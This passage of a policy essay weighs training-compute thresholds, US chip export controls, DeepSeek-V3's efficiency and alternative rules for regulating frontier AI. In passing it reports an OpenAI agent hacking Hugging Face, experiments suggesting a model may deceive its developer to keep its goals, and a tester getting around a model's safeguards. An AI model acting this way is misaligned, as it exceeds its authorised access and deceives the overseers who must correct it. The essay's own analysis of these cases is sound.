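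He saw little value in rules that covered only the largest companies, because they already took safety seriously and tested their models. That was easier to believe in 2024 than after July 2026, when, Stan reports, an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Evidently a large company that tests its models can still lose control of one, so a regulator has good reason to examine the biggest developers even if it examines nobody else.

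Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, also from 2024, argues that without the filter, every new model would need expensive tests for dangerous capabilities, which large companies could afford but many start-ups could not. Most of these tests would be wasted on models very unlikely to be dangerous. The article proposes a slowly rising threshold, so that regulators can test for new dangerous capabilities where they are likely to appear first. It deliberately does not address what to do when those capabilities later reach smaller models.

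Ball worries mainly about those later years, so the two essays disagree less than they seem to. A threshold can help a regulator find the first model able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon. If the compute needed to reproduce that model falls threefold each year, a developer might need only 1/27 as much three years later, and the same threshold would be little help in finding the copies.

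### What decays and what lasts

Heim and Koessler listed six features that made training compute useful to regulators. They have not held up equally well.

| Feature | How well it lasts |
|---|---|
| Compute tracks risk | Poorly for a fixed number. The same total now buys more capability each year, and models with similar totals can differ greatly |
| It is easy to measure | Well for pre-training, less well for distillation, synthetic data and reward models |
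| It is hard to avoid | Less well than in 2024, because distillation and longer inference can replace some training |
| Developers can calculate it before training | Well, since they still have to plan large runs in advance |
| Outsiders can verify it | Partly. Cloud companies can check chip-hours, but governments still rely on developers' reports |
| It tracks cost, so small firms escape | Well near the frontier, but a fixed number gradually comes to cover smaller firms |

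The features that keep their force help identify the largest developers before they train their next model. There are few such developers. Twelve developers made the 33 models on Epoch AI's 2025 list, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them. Computing power has also become more concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% early in 2024, according to Epoch AI.

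Setting the threshold too low is safer for this purpose than setting it too high. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP would have identified all the leading American developers in mid-2025, along with the Saudi oil company Aramco and a few others that a regulator could have dismissed quickly. Based on published estimates, a threshold of 10^26 would have identified only xAI and, less certainly, Anthropic. The estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was 6.4 × 10^25, below that threshold.

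## Which features of chip export controls lose their force?

Chip export controls are meant to keep Chinese developers from training the best models, whereas a compute threshold leaves a developer free to train a model of any size. In 2022 the controls depended mainly on a chip's speed and destination country. By the end of 2026 they also depended on who owned the buyer and who was renting the buyer's computers.

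### How the rules define a controlled chip

The rules rate a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its peak speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works with:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 312 × 16, or 4,992. Like the old MTOPS rating for computers, TPP is a theoretical figure that does not account for how fast the chip can read its memory.

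From October 2022, a company needed a licence to sell a chip to China if the chip had a TPP of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The transfer rate matters because developers split a large training run among thousands of chips, which constantly pass results to each other. Nvidia's A100 reached both limits. About a month later, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which calculated just as fast but had slower links. In 2023 it did the same with the much more powerful H100, offering a version with slower links called the H800.

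| Nvidia chip | TPP | Transfer rate (gigabytes per second) | Licence needed for China, 2022 rule | Licence needed for China, 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | About 15,800 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Not yet on sale | No, until April 2025 |

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security stopped using the transfer rate as a criterion, so a TPP of 4,800 was enough to require a licence. It also introduced performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. Without this measure, manufacturers could have sold small, dense chips with a TPP below 4,800 for buyers to join together. Chips with a performance density of at least 5.92 needed a licence if their TPP was at least 1,600. A second tier, with lighter restrictions, covered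 some less dense chips.

Nvidia designed its next chip for China, the H20, to fit just under the second tier, which began at a TPP of 2,400, or 1,600 for chips with a density of at least 3.2. The H20 had a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9. It calculated at only 15% of the H100's speed but read its memory faster, at 4,000 gigabytes a second compared with the H100's 3,350. A model has to read its parameters from memory repeatedly as it writes an answer, so the H20 was much better at inference than one would expect from its TPP. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, but in July it agreed to allow the sales.

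Ordinary products also reach a fixed limit as they improve. The 2023 revision covered Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games with a TPP of about 5,300, and Nvidia made a slightly slower version for China.

### From the chip to the customer

| Date | Measure | What it changed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First AI chip controls | Limits on a chip's speed and transfer rate |
| October 2023 | Revision | Limits on speed and density; licences also needed for Chinese-owned companies abroad |
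| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule | Limits on how many chips companies could send to most countries; never enforced |
| January 2026 | New licensing policy | Case-by-case review of sales of H200-class chips to China |
| 31 May 2026 | Guidance | How the controls apply to Chinese-owned companies abroad |
| 16 November 2026 | Interim final rule | Licences for chips in data centres that serve Chinese companies |

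With the AI Diffusion Rule, the Biden administration tried to control the number of chips as well as their speed. The rule, published as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), would have extended the licensing requirement for advanced chips to the whole world. Approved cloud companies could have placed at most 25% of their computing power outside the United States and its close allies, and at most 7% in any single country outside that group. An approved foreign company could have imported up to 320,000 chips through 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* puts the exemption for small orders at a combined TPP of 26,900,000 a year for each recipient, which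 is equivalent to about 1,700 H100s.

Chip companies and allied governments objected. In May 2025, two days before exporters had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

The next major change, in January 2026, made it easier to sell chips to China. A rule in the Federal Register (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case licence review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Its examples are the H200, which is an H100 with more and faster memory, and AMD's MI325X. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, so officials seem to have drawn the line around products already on sale, as they used to do for computers.

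The seller must show that its exports won't delay American orders, and an independent American laboratory must test samples of the chips. Sales of each product to China and Macau may not exceed half of its sales for use in the United States. The buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely, and the application must list remote users from China, Russia and six other places. Officials still presume that they will refuse applications to supply Chinese-owned companies in other countries, so a Chinese company could have a better chance of getting an H200 in Shanghai than in Singapore.

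Remote use had been a large gap in the controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decided in 2009 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014. A Chinese company that could not import a chip could therefore rent one abroad, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Wiley. The November 2026 rule narrows the exemption without abolishing it. The bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), presents the change as bringing remote access into line with the limits on shipments.

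The rule requires a licence for advanced chips if the supplier knows that they will go into a data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than 12,000,000 TPP in total, equivalent to about 758 H100s or H200s. Morrison Foerster notes that the limit applies to the combined total of linked data centres, so an operator cannot avoid it by splitting one system between two buildings. It also applies if a data centre starts serving Chinese customers after buying its chips. The firm says some of the bureau's statements about the legality of earlier rental deals are contestable, so companies may dispute how far the old exemption reached.

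These changes make compliance harder to check. A manufacturer can work out TPP from a chip's design, but a data centre has to find out who owns its customers. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, quotes the rule as requiring "robust due diligence" on direct and indirect ownership. But technical progress does not make ownership rules obsolete as it does limits on chip speed, because faster chips do not change where a company is based.

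### Diversion

Some chips reach China through other countries. To limit this, the November rule requires licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Secretary had found a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion. It exempts many American-owned buyers. Johnson cites reports that some chips from $12 billion of deals between Nvidia and the company Megaspeed may have gone to China. If even a small share did, that would add substantially to the $1 billion of smuggling that journalists had reported earlier.

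Diverted chips can easily supply one training run, but diversion would have to continue on a huge scale to supply a whole industry. Chips also wear out, and newer ones do the same work with less electricity, so a buyer who depends on diverted chips has to keep finding more. Location checks, which the Chip Security Act aims to require, would make diversion easier to detect.

### China's own chips

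A Chinese company does not need an American licence to buy a Chinese chip. *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* (Tom's Hardware) reports that analysts expect domestic manufacturers, led by Huawei and Cambricon, to take nearly all of the Chinese market. That share would give them revenue and customers, but they might still be unable to make enough chips to replace those China might otherwise have imported.

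Somala and Bye's *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, while Nvidia makes about 6 million. Huawei's best chip this year, the Ascend 950, is about a seventh as fast as Nvidia's B300 and half as fast as the H100, which came out in 2022. Nvidia therefore produces roughly 25 times as much computing power as Huawei. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to remain about four years behind through 2030.

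Their main reason is that the United States and its allies also restrict the machines that make chips. Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, cannot buy the lithography machines it needs to fit as many transistors into a given area as TSMC does. Somala and Bye do not expect China to produce its own before about 2030. Huawei can make larger chips, but these cost more and have more defects. It also plans to stack layers of circuits from 2030, two years after Nvidia reportedly will. Huawei plans a sevenfold improvement over two generations, which would make its chips match the B300 that Nvidia already sells.

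Huawei can make up for some of this by connecting more chips. Nvidia links 72 chips in a rack so that each can communicate with any other at full speed, while Huawei plans systems of 8,192. Huawei cannot connect all of them at the same speed, so chips that are farther apart communicate more slowly. Such a system also uses more electricity than Nvidia's for the same work. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei still has to make the additional chips.

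Satellite photographs allow a rough check on these estimates. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the power supply of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia from its rooftop cooling equipment, then used Huawei's sales to work out which chips were probably inside. They estimate that the site has as much computing power as 81,000 H100s (90% interval: 36,000 to 141,000). It is probably one of the largest AI data centres in China. Colossus 2, the SpaceX data centre in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much computing power.

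Algorithmic progress does not help SMIC print smaller transistors, so controls on chipmaking machines should stay effective longer than a limit on any one chip. China could still defeat these controls by learning to make the machines itself.

### How large is the gap?

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, a paper for Forethought, Parrack (2026) estimates that the United States has nine times as much AI compute as China. The China analyst Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (November 2026), puts the ratio at seven and says American developers are six to nine months ahead. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports a possible gap of up to nine months and lists the chip controls and a crackdown on distillation among the pressures on Chinese developers.

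The compute gap between the US and China is smaller than the gap between Nvidia and Huawei because China has other chipmakers and still owns many imported chips, including A800s and H800s bought legally. As the imported chips age, the national gap could widen even if Huawei keeps pace with Nvidia's growth.

Chip controls caused only part of the compute gap between Chinese and American AI companies. Kyle Chan told a U.S. House committee in April 2026 that Chinese developers were short of capital as well as chips. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent roughly $80 billion in 2025 alone. Without export controls, Chinese companies would have more compute, but probably still less than American ones.

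A ninefold gap in compute has produced a gap in capability of less than a year. This is surprising if algorithmic progress is slow. Suppose that Chinese developers can put a ninth as much compute into a model as American ones. If the compute needed to match an American model falls by a factor of g each year, their delay in years follows the same formula as the wait for any developer with a smaller budget:

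delay = log(9) / log(g)

The delay would be two years at 3x a year, 11 months at 10x, and about nine months at 20x, which is Scher's overall estimate. The observed gap therefore fits the faster estimates better. But the calculation is crude because it leaves out the growth of China's own compute during the delay and assumes that developers in both countries put the same share of their country's compute into their best model.

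That assumption may be badly wrong. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, a companion to a forecast of AI competition, argues that a country's lead depends on how much compute it concentrates in a single project. It estimates that Google has about 15% of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5% to 10% and DeepSeek barely 1%. In its scenario, China pools 10% of the world's compute in one national project, giving that project about as much as a leading American company has. Parrack also considers what would happen if China pooled its compute and the United States could not. Export controls cannot prevent such pooling, but they can limit the amount of compute available for it.

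### Do scarce chips slow research?

Algorithmic progress would threaten the controls less if a shortage of chips also slowed it down. Peter Barnett tested this in a 2025 paper, *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. He catalogued 36 innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated how much compute researchers had needed to develop each one. Capping researchers at either the compute used to train GPT-2, a language model from 2019, or eight H100 chips would still have allowed half of the innovations. Barnett concluded that caps alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

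But counting innovations gives a small improvement the same weight as the transformer. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer was the largest source of gains, mainly in large training runs. Both findings can be true because inventing a method can take much less compute than benefiting from it. The larger of the original transformer models was trained in three and a half days on eight chips, each much slower than an H100, and either of Barnett's caps would have allowed it.

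Barnett's caps also apply to each innovation separately, while a chip shortage limits how many ideas a company can test. A company with 100,000 chips can run 12,500 eight-chip experiments at once. Running many experiments helps even if each is small, because most ideas fail and researchers cannot predict which will work. They also need some large runs to check whether results from small models hold for large ones. Parrack expects the advantage of having more chips to grow as AI systems do more of the research, because extra compute will then provide more researchers as well as more experiments.

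Scarcity might still push companies to find efficient methods sooner, as Lind and Mastanduno suggest. This would offset the shortage only if companies gained more from the pressure to economise than they lost from the experiments they could not run. Nobody has measured either effect well, and the best-known example supports both sides of the argument.

### DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024. In the technical report, the company said it had trained V3 on 2,048 H800s for a total of 2.788 million chip-hours, which would cost about $5.6 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. On many tests, V3 scored about as well as the leading American models that did not use long reasoning.

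V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them at a time, which greatly reduces the work. A standard approximation puts training compute at six operations for each active parameter and each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is a third of the EU's threshold and about a sixth of the compute used for GPT-4.

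DeepSeek's engineers worked around the H800's slow links. They limited how many servers processed each token, scheduled calculations to run while data was moving, and set aside part of each chip to manage the traffic. They also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers. By the estimate above, the chips averaged about 35% of their rated 16-bit speed during pre-training. Meta reported 38% to 43% for its largest Llama 3.1 model, which it trained on unrestricted H100s. The comparison overstates DeepSeek's efficiency, since 8-bit arithmetic should have made its chips faster. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the estimate that a Chinese company might need three H800s to do the work of one H100.

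Critics of the controls can point out that DeepSeek reached or nearly reached the frontier with chips that the United States had deliberately weakened. The shortage of better chips may even have helped, since engineers with H100s would have had less reason to improve communication between chips. DeepSeek's methods are also public, so other Chinese developers can use them.

Supporters reply that ordinary algorithmic progress would produce a model like V3. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in January 2025 that training costs were already falling about fourfold a year, so a model several times cheaper than the previous year's American ones was to be expected. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and has an interest in the outcome, and it has since urged the US government to tighten compute controls and to stop Chinese companies from distilling American models. But a rough check supports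 Amodei on this point. V3 used a sixth of GPT-4's compute and came out 21 months later, which implies that the compute needed fell by a factor of 2.8 a year. V3 was the better model, so the true rate was higher, but still within the range of published estimates.

Supporters also note that DeepSeek bought its H800s while the first version of the rules allowed it, so V3 is weak evidence of how well the stricter 2023 limits work. The $5.6 million figure excludes earlier research, failed experiments and the cost of owning the chips. The consultancy SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 H100-generation chips, roughly 24 times as many as it used for the final run. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money.

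DeepSeek-V3 is strong evidence that chip controls cannot keep a well-run company from reaching a given level of capability for long. It is much weaker evidence that extra chips would not have helped DeepSeek do more, and the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, evidently thought they would have.

Under the November 2026 rule, a data centre abroad would need a licence to rent DeepSeek a cluster as large as the one that trained V3, whose 2,048 H800s had a combined TPP of about 32 million. But a customer with 758 H800s, about the most the rule allows without a licence, could repeat that training run in five months. If training methods have become three times as efficient each year since V3 came out, the same customer could train an equally capable model in about 17 days.

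### Limits on total quantity

Algorithmic progress does not wear away every effect of a shortage. The number of models that a country can train depends on its total compute and on how much each model takes:

number of models = total compute / compute per model

If the compute needed to train a model falls tenfold, a country and its rival can both train ten times as many models as before. If the country has nine times as much compute as its rival, it can still train nine times as many models. The same ratio holds for the experiments they can run and the questions their models can answer, provided that both have equally good methods.

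A limit on a country's total compute therefore keeps much of its force even after export controls can no longer stop that country from reaching a particular capability. How much this matters depends on what the government wants to prevent. Parrack argues that a country with more compute can run more AI workers throughout its economy and, if necessary, its armed forces. A rival with an equally good model but a ninth of the compute could run far fewer copies. But someone who wants a model's help to make a biological weapon may need only one copy, so a limit on national totals would do little to stop them.

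Chinese developers can also release open-weight models, which customers elsewhere run on their own hardware, including American chips that they bought legally. The models can therefore reach more users than the developers' own chips could serve. A chip shortage in China limits what Chinese companies and the Chinese government can do with those models, but not how widely people elsewhere use them.

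The current rules do not cap China's total compute. The threshold for rented chips applies to each data centre, or to each group of linked ones, so the total depends on how many unconnected operators serve Chinese customers. The January rule limits quantity, but it allows China to buy up to half as many of each approved chip as American customers do. If officials licensed sales up to that limit, the United States would have only a two-to-one advantage in those chips, far below its present lead of seven or nine to one.

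## What could replace a fixed training-compute threshold?

A government has four main alternatives to a fixed threshold. It could change the threshold over time, regulate large developers instead of large models, regulate any model that testing shows to have dangerous abilities, or issue orders about individual models. The United States tried the last two in 2026.

### Thresholds that move

According to Maldonado, in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, the European Commission can amend the EU's threshold by delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, and the AI Act names more efficient algorithms and hardware as reasons to do so. A developer above the threshold can also avoid the extra duties by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The Commission can therefore exempt harmless models one by one without raising the threshold for everyone.

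The Commission also needs a rule for companies that modify someone else's model. Under its 2025 guidelines, a company generally counts as the developer of a new model if its modification used more than a third as much compute as the original training. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, set a fixed threshold instead. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, fine-tuning a covered model with more than 3 × 10^25 operations would have made it a separate covered model. A fractional threshold rises with the compute used to train the original model, but it can miss very effective modifications that use less compute. A company that gave another developer's model the kind of reasoning training behind o1 or R1-Zero would probably stay below the EU threshold.

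A threshold set in dollars permits more compute as prices fall. SB 1047's sponsors amended it to cover only models that also cost at least $100 million in compute. New York's RAISE Act at first had the same cost floor and also covered distilled models, but amendments in March 2026 removed both provisions. If hardware price-performance improves 1.3x a year, $100 million, which bought 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP in 2024, will buy about 5.2 × 10^26 in 2029. A cost floor therefore keeps small companies exempt, but the models it exempts can be more capable each year.

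Legislators could also tie the threshold to the leading models. The AI Act already defines "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced models. Maldonado wants Congress to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, to write a definition that changes with the technology. A relative threshold would also keep the regulator's workload steady. Under Kumar and Manning's forecast, a threshold at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run would cover only about 15 new models a year.

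The trouble comes with the followers. Suppose a dangerous capability first appears in the largest training run so far, which used C operations, and that the threshold is always a tenth of the largest run. If the largest run grows 5x a year, and the compute needed for the capability falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years:

threshold = (C / 10) × 5^t

compute needed = C / g^t

A copy escapes the rising threshold once the compute needed to train it drops below that threshold, which happens after log(10)/log(5g) years, or about ten months if g is 3 and seven months if g is 10. A fixed threshold of C/10 would have covered the copies for longer, about 2.1 years if g is 3 and one year if g is 10. Raising the threshold as the leading companies use more compute helps regulators find new dangers, but it makes them lose track of old ones sooner. A model that can help someone make a biological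 weapon remains dangerous after those companies train a better one.

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule contained a different kind of relative limit. Its licence requirement for unpublished weights began at 10^26 operations but, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the rule exempted any model less powerful than the best open-weight model, however much compute was used to train it. The limit would have risen each time somebody published the weights of a stronger model.

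Tying the limit to the best open-weight model makes sense for an export control, since there is little point in withholding weights from foreigners who can download better ones. Officials kept raising the limit on exported computers for the same reason. The weakness in both cases is that the limit follows what is available, regardless of how dangerous it is. The developer of the best open-weight model, who might well be Chinese, would also have decided how much the American government could control.

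### Rules for large developers

Dean Ball, who criticised compute thresholds in 2024, and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025) that the law should regulate companies rather than try to pick out particular models. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration. A legislature could choose another amount, count only spending on compute, or combine spending with a compute threshold.

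One proposal is to regulate AI developers more like banks than like drug makers. A drug usually stays as safe as it was when it left the factory, so regulators can approve drugs one at a time. A bank's products can become risky overnight if the bank's procedures fail, so regulators supervise the whole institution. An AI company resembles a bank because some of its most serious risks do not come from any single model. For example, a foreign government might steal a training method, or an employee might sabotage the company's safety systems. A developer might also run hundreds of small models together, each far below a compute threshold.

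Regulating companies also avoids some awkward questions about counting compute. A training run often fails and restarts from a saved copy, and a law based on compute has to specify whether the repeated work counts. If models come to learn continuously while people use them, a legislature will have to decide where training ends. And if a model above the threshold invents a more efficient design, its successor may fall below the threshold. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach, a company would report at regular intervals on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies it had found in its models, without having to decide whether an updated model was legally a new one.

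Falling costs weaken a spending trigger less than a training threshold, because the leading developers have spent their savings on more research. The trigger also counts spending on experiments, which a threshold for individual models leaves out. The dollar figure would still need occasional changes as the industry grew. But Ball and Ramakrishnan expect the list of leading companies to change much more slowly than the list of leading models, and think legislators without technical training could follow it more easily.

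A company might try to avoid the rules by dividing its research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that courts and regulators have long experience with this tactic. Banking regulators, for example, look at who controls a group of companies, not just at each company's accounts. Only five to ten American firms build frontier systems, so an attempt to split one up would be fairly obvious.

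California's SB 53 uses revenue only to decide which developers above its compute threshold have the heavier duties, and a draft bill in the US House would do the same nationally. The revenue test therefore can't cover a rich company whose models all fall below the compute threshold. Revenue is also a poor measure of research. A start-up that had raised billions of dollars but sold nothing would fall below the $500 million revenue threshold, though the spending trigger would cover it.

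Neither test catches a small developer that reaches a dangerous capability cheaply. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this, and call it perhaps the more worrying objection. They write that their approach may not be adequate if dangerous capabilities spread far behind the frontier, and that they have no very good answer. A second set of rules could cover a manageable number of smaller firms, but there might soon be too many. Restrictions on who may possess or use powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close cooperation between governments. They still think the largest developers would need separate rules, because new dangers would continue to appear there first. Their proposal could therefore replace the threshold as a filter, but it would not stop dangerous people from getting older capabilities.

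### Tests for dangerous abilities

A third approach is to test models for specific dangerous capabilities. A law might cover any model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen, or that can find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software, whether its training took 10^24 operations or 10^27. Falling costs would not make such a trigger obsolete, just as cheaper DNA synthesis did not do so to lists of toxin genes.

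Falling compute costs make an evaluation-based threshold more expensive to apply. Suppose a thorough evaluation costs $200,000. At 2024 prices, that would add about 0.3% to the cost of a training run of 10^26 FLOP, but 29% to the cost of a run of 10^24. Evaluators would also have many more models to examine, since hundreds of developers can afford the smaller run. Automated tests could lower the cost, as they did for screening DNA orders, but expert judgement is harder to automate.

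Maldonado and Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* both favour capability tests. *Five Questions* calls compute "a screen, not a definition of risk" and recommends that regulators combine any trigger with evaluations for dangerous capabilities. It also recommends that they look for important changes after training, and consider how many people use a model and whether its developer has published the weights. Epoch AI's joint article with Google DeepMind's policy writers likewise suggests using compute alongside automated benchmarks and expert testing.

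Ball and Ramakrishnan object that dangerous properties will probably emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure. Experts also disagree about which properties matter. For example, some experiments suggest that a model may deceive its developer to avoid having its goals changed, but researchers dispute how well these results predict behaviour outside the laboratory. If the law applies only after somebody has found a danger, regulators won't get information when they most need it.

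A capability trigger can also discourage developers from testing their models, because a company comes under regulation if it finds that its model can help make a weapon, but not if it never runs the test. A legislature could make tests compulsory, but it would then have to decide which companies must run them. Testing every model would be wasteful, so the law would need a simpler measure, such as compute or spending, to select models for testing. A capability trigger can therefore replace a compute threshold for deciding when strict duties apply, but not for deciding which models to test.

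### Orders about particular models

In 2026 the US government began to make decisions about individual models. The process began in April, when Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was exceptionally good at hacking. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order, which does not mention training compute, gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark for models' hacking skills and to choose the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify.

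The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other partners. The government would help choose which partners got early access. An article in Lawfare says that a draft allowed 90 days, and that one worry about the draft was that voluntary review could become licensing. The final order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence.

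Ten days after the president signed it, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, could use Mythos 5 or its sister model Fable 5. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that the company could not reliably sort users by nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone within hours. A tester, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the method could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method had revealed only a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models also had.

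On 26 June the department let a group of trusted partners use Mythos 5. The same day, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of customers at the government's request. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the department lifted its controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June. Anthropic then restored Fable 5 worldwide, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). GPT-5.6 had approval for a general launch by 8 July.

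Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the letter treated remote use of a model as an export, contrary to the department's earlier opinions. If the letter controlled the models themselves, and not just their weights or source code, that was also new. The department relied partly on a rule about military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, yet it required a licence for every foreigner in the world. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog treats export rules as a strained fit for the purpose and considers whether another legal authority would have been better.

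In his August article *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a think tank, argues that these steps together amount to licensing, though he accepts that no single step did. He argues that after the government had forced one company to withdraw its best models, the government's requests to other companies were voluntary in name only. The Foundation for American Innovation's commentary *What Should Be Done*, published on 26 June 2026, had already called the June order an involuntary approval system in practice.

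The framework's secrecy strengthens Conner's case. The administration finished the voluntary framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still secret a month later, when Conner (2026) wrote in Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders could not tell which models it covered, who had access to it, or whether it barred developers from sharing their models with foreign governments. Without published criteria, an official could favour one company over another and nobody could show that the decision was unfair.

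Many critics object more to the method than to the power itself. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote days before the letter that the government should be able to block a model if outside testers found unacceptable risks, provided there were protections against political favouritism. Conner concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with public disclosure, court review and perhaps a right for Congress to overrule the president. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticises the June decision for following no formal testing process or agreed threshold.

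An order that names a model does not go out of date as training gets cheaper, and the government can issue one within hours of discovering a problem. But it covers only the model it names. Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities, and each cheaper imitation would need another order. An order also cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. A second article in Lawfare reports that, in late 2024, Chinese open-weight models had less than 2% of the traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many models. By 2026 they had about 61% of the use of the top models there. The article argues that sudden American bans will drive more foreign customers towards Chinese models.

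Mayer Brown suggests that the Commerce Department could instead publish the technical features that concern it as an entry on the export control list. Every developer would then know which features were controlled. This would replace individual orders with a general capability trigger, which, like any such trigger, would need sound tests.

### A small developer with an old frontier capability

Suppose a company with $20 million in annual revenue trains a model with 10^24 FLOP in December 2026, and the model matches a frontier model from two years earlier. If the older model took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, as GPT-4o is estimated to have taken, the new one used one thirty-eighth as much compute. The compute efficiency of training methods would have had to improve about 6.2x a year, which is well within the range of published estimates. At 2024 prices, the final training run would cost about $700,000.

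| Rule | Would it cover this company? |
|---|---|
| EU threshold, amended by the Commission | Only if the Commission cut the number from 10^25 to 10^24 or below |
| Threshold at a tenth of the largest known run | No. The threshold would be about 5 × 10^25, or 50 times too high |
| Diffusion Rule's limit for weights | No. The model is 100 times below 10^26 |
| $1 billion in research spending | Almost certainly not. That is 50 times the company's revenue |
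| California's SB 53 | No. The model is too small and the company's revenue is 25 times too low |
| Capability trigger | Yes, if the older model crossed the danger line and someone tests the new one |
| June 2026 framework | Only if the model meets the secret hacking standard, and the company may still decline to take part |
| Export control order | Possibly, if officials notice the model before the company publishes its weights |

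The European Commission could try to close the gap by using its power to designate models below the threshold. But the AI Act compares a model's capabilities with those of the most advanced models, so a model two years behind them would be hard to designate for its capabilities. The Commission would probably have to rely on the model's impact, such as a very large number of users.

Missing this company is often the right result, because most models that were impressive two years ago are now ordinary products. But the gap is dangerous, however small the developer, if the older model was, for example, the first that could guide a novice through making a biological weapon.

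By then, however, regulators would have had two years to study the older model and could write a narrow test for the one ability that worried them. This should be much cheaper than searching a new model for every possible danger. The best arrangement is therefore probably to use a relative threshold or a spending trigger to find new dangers at the frontier, and narrow capability tests to catch later models that have the same abilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan have doubts about capability triggers, but allow that one might be reasonable for models that clearly show highly dangerous abilities.

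The follower would also have to know about the test. *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* points out that because the American benchmark is classified, a developer can learn whether its model is covered only by approaching the government. OpenAI and Anthropic talk to officials regularly, but a company with $20 million in revenue may not realise it has anything to ask about. Publishing the test would let such companies check themselves, but it might also show attackers which abilities to look for and let developers train their models to fail it. A government laboratory that tested small companies' models in confidence would avoid some of these problems, if it had enough staff to work quickly.

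## Can monitoring of chips and data centres outlast limits on their sale?

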